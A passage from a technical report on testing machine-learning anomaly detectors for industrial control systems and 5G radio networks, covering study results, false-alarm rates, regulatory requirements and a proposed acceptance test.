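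| Variational autoencoder | Graphics processor | 1.31 ms | 26,000 | 88.9% |

The FPGAs responded about four times as fast. Because they store a model's numbers less precisely, the variational autoencoder (a version that adds random variation to its compressed data) lost four to five percentage points of accuracy, while the plain autoencoder lost almost none.

Speed is therefore not the main obstacle for a small model. The best version still misclassified more than 7% of packets. Coldwell and colleagues do not give a separate false-positive rate, but a detector that flagged 8% of 33,000 normal packets per second would raise about 2,600 false alarms every second. The models also read message contents, so such a detector would need access to unencrypted messages.

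### Radio measurements against flow records

When a phone floods a server, its use of the radio link also changes. *Cross-Layer Intrusion Detection in 5G O-RAN*, published in June 2026, tested whether a detector does better with radio measurements, flow records or both. It used 42 recordings from Netslab, a research group at University College Dublin that recorded normal traffic and simulated attacks on a physical O-RAN testbed. Ten recordings contained normal traffic, and the rest contained single-source and distributed floods, network probes, password guessing and attacks on web services.

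The detectors examined ten-second windows of data, with a new window starting every two seconds. The researchers kept each recording entirely in the training, validation or test set and repeated the experiment with ten different splits. If they had split the windows at random, 41 of the 42 recordings would have appeared in more than one set.

They set each alarm threshold so that 1% of the windows from normal training recordings would exceed it. An attack counted as detected if at least one of its windows caused an alarm. The table gives the average share of attacks that each of the seven models detected:

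| Model | Flow records | Radio measurements | Average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85% | 96% | 85% |
| XGBoost | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| Random forest | 64% | 92% | 66% |
| Residual neural network | 44% | 83% | 75% |
| GRU (a recurrent network) | 63% | 75% | 77% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 71% | 100% | 76% |
| Transformer | 67% | 67% | 77% |

Every model performed at least as well with radio measurements as with flow records. Radio measurements are also easier to obtain, because the near-real-time controller already receives them. Deep learning offered no consistent advantage. The temporal convolutional network had the best detection rate, but logistic regression came second and the transformer came last.

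Combining radio data with flow records helped little. Averaging the scores raised the detection rate for two models and lowered it for five, although none of these differences was statistically significant. An attack may stand out in the radio data but barely in the flow records, and averaging then lowers its score. Training another model to combine the scores raised the best area under the ROC curve from 0.961 to 0.973 but lowered the same model's detection rate from 96% to 68%.

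Using both sources did help all seven models name the type of attack, raising macro-F1 by 0.04 to 0.11, but the best score was only 0.68. Depending on the model, data source and window length, the models labelled 27% to 46% of the windows with single-source denial-of-service attacks as normal. Some of these attacks hold connections open while sending very little data, so their ten-second averages look like light ordinary use.

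With radio data, the temporal convolutional network detected 79% of attacks in the first ten-second window and all of them within 60 seconds. The early detections are stronger evidence because chance could explain fewer of them. About 26 overlapping windows fit into the first minute, so if each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 23% of attacks would count as detected by chance within that minute, compared with about 1% in the first window.

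Ten seconds is ten times the longest cycle of the near-real-time controller. A detector this slow could help an operator end a flooding attack lasting minutes, but it could not stop a short attack or block the first harmful packets. Shorter windows might raise alarms sooner, but the study gives detection times only for the ten-second version.

Detection may also be harder in a busy cell. The radio measurements were totals and averages over all active devices, so a single attacker would change them less among hundreds of phones than among a few test devices.

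### Finding faults in the radio network

Fault tests measure whether a detector notices poor performance, whatever its cause. Liao and colleagues, one of whom works at Ericsson, built RANGAN to detect contention, where several tasks compete for the same network capacity. It uses two transformer-based networks. One generates artificial measurements, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. On data from a testbed with five devices, RANGAN found 93% of the anomalous windows. 75% of its alarms were correct, and the other 1,585 were false. An ordinary autoencoder found 83% of the anomalous windows, and 66% of its alarms were correct.

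RANGAN's precision was 75% when it processed windows of 60 measurements at a time, but 31% with windows of 20. Longer windows give the model more context, but they also make anomalies more common, because a window counts as anomalous if any measurement in it is. The published scores imply about 5,100 anomalous windows at the longer length and 2,100 at the shorter one. Some of the gain in precision therefore comes from a higher base rate of anomalies, which an operator with rare faults would not have.

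Liao and colleagues also report that the model does not yet generalise to other faults, such as radio interference or overloaded software elsewhere in the base station. To cover those faults, an operator would need a broader model or several specialised ones, each of which would add false alarms.

A simple model again did better than a neural network at predicting severe drops in a user's connection speed. Azkaei and colleagues found that a random forest detected 86% of the drops with a precision of 86%, while an autoencoder detected 73% with a precision of 78%. The comparison favours the random forest because it learned from labelled examples. An isolation forest, which needs no labels, had a precision of 95% but detected only half of the drops.

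All their models were fast enough for the near-real-time controller in this small test, taking 0.19 to 2.49 milliseconds to check 20 users. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of users, so the slowest model would need about 125 milliseconds for 1,000. These figures exclude the time needed to collect and process the measurements, and the researchers had not yet tried the system on a live testbed.

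DAST, a system that Spinelli and colleagues published in June 2026, uses plots of a network's measurements to detect anomalies. One AI model describes the plots in words. A language model then compares the descriptions with written knowledge about how each connection in an O-RAN network should behave, and a final model examines the suspicious measurements more closely. The system needs no training on the network's own data. Without the written knowledge, its F1 score fell from 0.911 to 0.652.

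Spinelli and colleagues tested DAST by adding delay or packet loss to four connections in a testbed. They call these disturbances attacks, but a failing or congested link could have the same effects, so the results show that DAST detects degraded service rather than intruders. Many of the disturbances were severe, as even the mildest packet loss was typically about 25% and the longest delays were around five seconds. DAST still missed about a third of the problems on the connection that carries control messages between the distributed and central units.

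Only 57 of the 1,062 tests used normal traffic, so false alarms had little effect on the F1 score. DAST raised a false alarm in nine of those 57 tests, or 16%. It examines about 200 seconds of data at a time, so at that rate it would raise about 68 false alarms a day. Both figures are very uncertain because the 57 tests came from only 19 recordings, each tested three times. Spinelli and colleagues intend the system to report problems to people or to other software that sorts alarms, not to act within the radio network's fast control cycles.

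### No false-alarm rates from live networks

None of these studies reports a false-alarm rate from an operator's live network. Samarakoon and colleagues explain that operators are usually reluctant to share live traffic because doing so could violate customers' privacy or expose weaknesses. Some experiments come closer to real conditions than others. Spinelli and colleagues reproduced traffic patterns from a commercial network, but on a testbed with two devices. Sharma and colleagues used recordings from a commercial network, but did not test the detection of attacks or faults.

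The Dublin data cannot fill this gap because each test included only one normal recording, but the alarm threshold allows a rough estimate. With a new window every two seconds, flagging 1% of normal windows would mean 432 false alarms a day for each base station, or 21,600 for a city with 50 stations. Grouping alarms from overlapping windows would reduce these numbers. The size of the reduction depends on how normal traffic varies in each cell, which an operator would have to measure on its own network.

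## When may a detector act without a person, and what should be tested first?

An operator usually has to decide how much a detector may do before knowing how often it will be wrong. The decision depends on the cost of a mistake. A detector can advise a person, block network traffic, or change or stop a physical process:

| Use | Cost of a false alarm | Time to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Advising an operator | Minutes of an engineer's or analyst's time | Nothing to undo |
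| Blocking traffic | A customer or device loses its connection | Usually minutes, once someone notices |
| Changing or stopping a process | Lost production, an outage or damaged equipment | Hours or days |

The second and third uses overlap on a control network, because blocking a command to close a valve leaves the valve open.

Suppose a wrong automatic action costs $D$, and acting at once during a real attack saves $L$ compared with waiting for a person to check the alarm. If a share $P$ of alarms is real, acting automatically pays off on average when

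$$P > \frac{D}{D+L}$$

In an invented example, a plant's detector raises three false alarms a day and catches one real attack a year, so about one alarm in 1,100 is real. Automatic shutdown would wrongly stop the plant three times a day, and would be worthwhile only if it saved over 1,000 times as much in a real attack as a false shutdown costs. Automatically blocking outside addresses could be worthwhile with the same detector. If wrongly blocking an address for ten minutes costs $10 and blocking a real attacker early saves $20,000, blocking breaks even when about one alarm in 2,000 is real.

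### Passive monitoring and separate safety systems

Plants usually monitor passively. The detector examines a copy of the traffic or readings and cannot send anything back, so the process keeps running if the detector crashes or raises a false alarm. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, recommends pushing data out of the control network instead of giving an AI system lasting access to it. An intruder who takes over the detector then has no ready path to the controllers.

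Many plants also have a safety system with its own sensors, controller and valves. It follows a few fixed rules, such as cutting off fuel when pressure passes a limit. If the ordinary controls let pressure rise dangerously once in ten years and the safety system fails one time in 100, an accident should happen about once in 1,000 years. This assumes the two systems fail independently. A learned detector that could override the safety system, or that supplied its readings, would undermine that assumption.

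Fixed rules can also cause false shutdowns, as happened at the Hatch nuclear plant in 2008. But engineers can examine a fixed rule and work out in advance which readings will trigger it. This is much harder with a neural network.

### When waiting for a person takes too long

Power grids already have equipment that acts without a person. When generation falls short of demand, the grid's frequency drops, and this equipment disconnects some customers to prevent a wider blackout. NERC's *CIP-015-1*, a security standard from the body that writes reliability rules for North American grids, covers utilities whose systems can cut at least 300 megawatts in this way. These systems react to a measured frequency or voltage, so their use does not justify automatic action based on a learned anomaly score.

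Some attacks spread too quickly for a person to stop. At the large Polish heat and power plant, canary files stopped a destructive program only after it had spread to more than 100 machines. Ordinary programs have little reason to change such files, so a false alarm was unlikely. Fast automatic decisions are easier to justify in a 5G radio network, since a mistaken handover does little harm.

Speed matters less in the early stages of an intrusion. An early alarm in the Ukrainian and Polish attacks would have left a person days or even months to investigate.

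An operator who needs a fast response can limit the harm from mistakes by making blocks expire after ten minutes, capping the number of blocks per hour, and exempting controllers and safety equipment. Another option is to disconnect the plant from the office network automatically, provided the plant can run safely without the connection.

### What the official texts require

The main texts are the North American standard, the joint guidance led by CISA, and the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. None of them sets a minimum recall or a maximum number of false alarms:

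| Text | Status in December 2026 | Accuracy | False alarms | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC standard | Approved, compliance not yet due | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Know when the system can fail | Compare with the base rate | Limit AI control without a person |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | "Appropriate" level | No limit | Required |

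CIP-015-1 requires utilities to collect data on traffic inside their protected networks, detect anomalous activity and evaluate it to decide what to do. It applies to the control systems with the greatest potential impact on the grid, and to medium-impact ones that outside computers can reach. The drafters did not define "anomalous" because they considered the dictionary definition adequate, according to NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2024). A utility could therefore use a neural network or a simple list of permitted connections. The suggested evidence of compliance is documentation, such as configuration settings and records of detected events, so a utility might comply with a detector that misses most attacks.

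FERC, the US energy regulator, approved the standard in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), an order that took effect on 2 September 2025. An earlier order had asked for methods that identify anomalies "with a high level of confidence", but gave no figure. Trade associations warned that monitoring more systems could cause false positives and alert fatigue. FERC replied that utilities could reduce both by choosing their own alert thresholds and baselines. Letting utilities choose makes sense because networks differ, but it also allows a utility to set its threshold so high that the detector finds very little.

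FERC also gave NERC 12 months to extend monitoring to systems that control or record access to the protected networks and sites. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-015-2* (2025) describes a draft that would do so while keeping the requirement for "one or more" methods of evaluating anomalies. Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems* reports that the original standard's requirements start about three years after the order, and that many utilities have another two years to comply.

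The standard requires utilities to keep data about anomalous activity until they have dealt with it, but lets them discard the rest. This could make detectors harder to test, because testers need recordings of ordinary traffic to count false alarms and look for attacks that the detector missed. Utilities should therefore keep more than the minimum.

The CISA guidance warns that false alarms can distract operators and cause unnecessary downtime. It tells operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, but it sets no limit on false alarms. In its fictional example of a system that predicts generator failures, the targets include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but false alarms need only be "rare".

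CISA advises operators to limit AI control of equipment "without a human in the loop", partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also advises operators to consider established tools before more complex AI, even though companies that sell AI-based monitoring, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to the document.

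### Safety component or security tool?

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties cover AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, a component qualifies as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

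The EU AI Act's explanatory introduction excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" (*Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, ai-act-law.eu), so the high-risk duties don't apply to a detector that only reports intrusions in a grid's network traffic.

Detectors that examine physical readings are harder to classify. The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* list anomaly detection in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown, but not when a human operator checks the anomalies. Many detectors would fit both descriptions, because an operator who checks an anomaly may then decide to shut something down.

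The examples for 5G are clearer and exclude systems that predict network load or optimise the network. A detector that only looks for slow connections would probably also be exempt.

Giving a detector more power to act could change its classification under the EU AI Act. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can be a safety component solely because of the consequences of a malfunction, whatever its stated purpose. A detector that can open circuit breakers might therefore qualify, even if its vendor sells it as a security product. The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, but another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, expects national authorities to follow them. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), the Commission scheduled the final version for the end of 2026.

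Articles 14 and 15 of the Act require that people can oversee a high-risk system and intervene, and that the provider declares its accuracy. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also moved AI in machinery, which matters more to an ordinary factory, to separate rules that should apply by 2 August 2028.

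### An acceptance test based on known failures

Because the official texts leave the numbers to operators, each operator needs its own test. CISA recommends starting on dedicated test equipment, then using realistic systems with real hardware, and only then moving to the live system. The following steps would expose failures that researchers have already found or that follow from how layered pipelines work:

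| Step | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|
| Silent trial on the site's own data | Good scores on other data that do not carry over to this site. |
| Alarm budget fixed in advance | Good ranking but few detections at a tolerable alarm rate, as with the autoencoder on the sodium loop's frozen sensors. |
| Attack types held out of training | Recognition of familiar attacks only, as on the gas-pipeline testbed. |
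| Recall reported for each stage | A fast stage that discards attacks before the slow stage can examine them. |
| Load test at peak traffic | Growing queues, or traffic that no stage examines. |
| Simple baseline | A neural network that does worse than PCA or a fixed rule. |
| Date for retesting | A threshold that no longer fits, as happened within days on the SWaT data. |

In a silent trial, the detector runs on live data and records its alarms, but nobody relies on them. Staff investigate the alarms afterwards to learn which were real. The trial should include maintenance work and a software update, as well as a startup and a shutdown if it takes place at a plant. At a budgeted rate of three false alarms a day, a 30-day trial should produce about 90. If the alarms were independent, the total would usually fall between 70 and 110, but they often come in clusters, so a longer trial is safer.

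The more harm a false alarm can do, the longer the trial has to be. If an operator will accept one wrongful block a week, three weeks without a false alarm would give about 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. If the operator will accept only one false shutdown every ten years, the same confidence requires 30 years without one. No trial can last that long, which is a strong reason to leave automatic shutdowns to simpler safety systems that engineers can analyse in advance.

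Testers learn little about missed attacks from a silent trial, because few or no attacks will happen during it. They therefore have to stage attacks, including types the developers did not use to train the detector. Even if the detector finds all of 20 independent attacks, its true recall could be as low as 86%. Attacking a running plant is dangerous, so testers can alter recorded readings instead, as Blakely did. For attacks where the controls' reaction matters, testers can use spare equipment.

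Results for each stage help the operator decide what to improve. If the fast stage escalates 16 of 20 test attacks and the slow stage flags 15 of those, the fast stage accounts for four of the five misses. Catching those four would require a better fast stage or a lower escalation threshold.

The load test should include many simultaneous connections. Replaying a recording faster is not enough, because that also shortens the connections. Testers should also stage a quiet attack during a flood of traffic, and report whether the detector found it and what share of the traffic went unexamined.

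The simple baseline must run on the same data and with the same alarm budget as the neural network. At a plant, the baseline could be PCA alongside the existing limit alarms, and on a network it could be logistic regression or a list of permitted connections. If the neural network finds no more attacks than the baseline, the operator has little reason to accept the extra cost and complexity.

Before installation, the operator should set a date for retesting the detector. The operator should also retest it after any retraining, major software update or change in the layout of the plant or network. CISA also recommends setting performance thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. For example, staff might switch off the detector if it exceeds its alarm budget by 50% for a week.

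### Attackers who adapt

Most published tests use attacks fixed in advance. A real intruder may buy the same product, steal the model or try small changes to learn what causes an alarm.

The three-sensor pump shows how much this knowledge can help an intruder. Its autoencoder keeps only the average of the readings and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.002. If all three readings are 0.60, forging a flow of 0.20 gives a score of about 0.036 and causes an alarm. An intruder who knows the threshold could instead forge a flow of 0.51, which scores 0.0018. An intruder who controls all three sensors could report 0.90 for each and score zero, because the readings still agree. A test that used only the forged flow of 0.20 would give a recall of 100%, even though the detector misses the other two attacks.

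Adaptive attackers can also exploit false alarms. If a detector can shut down a plant, an intruder who can imitate an anomaly can cause a shutdown without access to the shutdown controls. If the detector can block traffic, an intruder might get a legitimate device disconnected by forging messages from it. An intruder can also cause so many false alarms that staff raise the alarm threshold or stop responding.

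CISA tells operators to include misleading inputs and contaminated training data in their threat models, and to have testers attack AI systems regularly. An operator testing an anomaly detector could give the testers the model and its threshold, then measure how much damage they can do without setting off an alarm and how easily they can trigger an automatic response.
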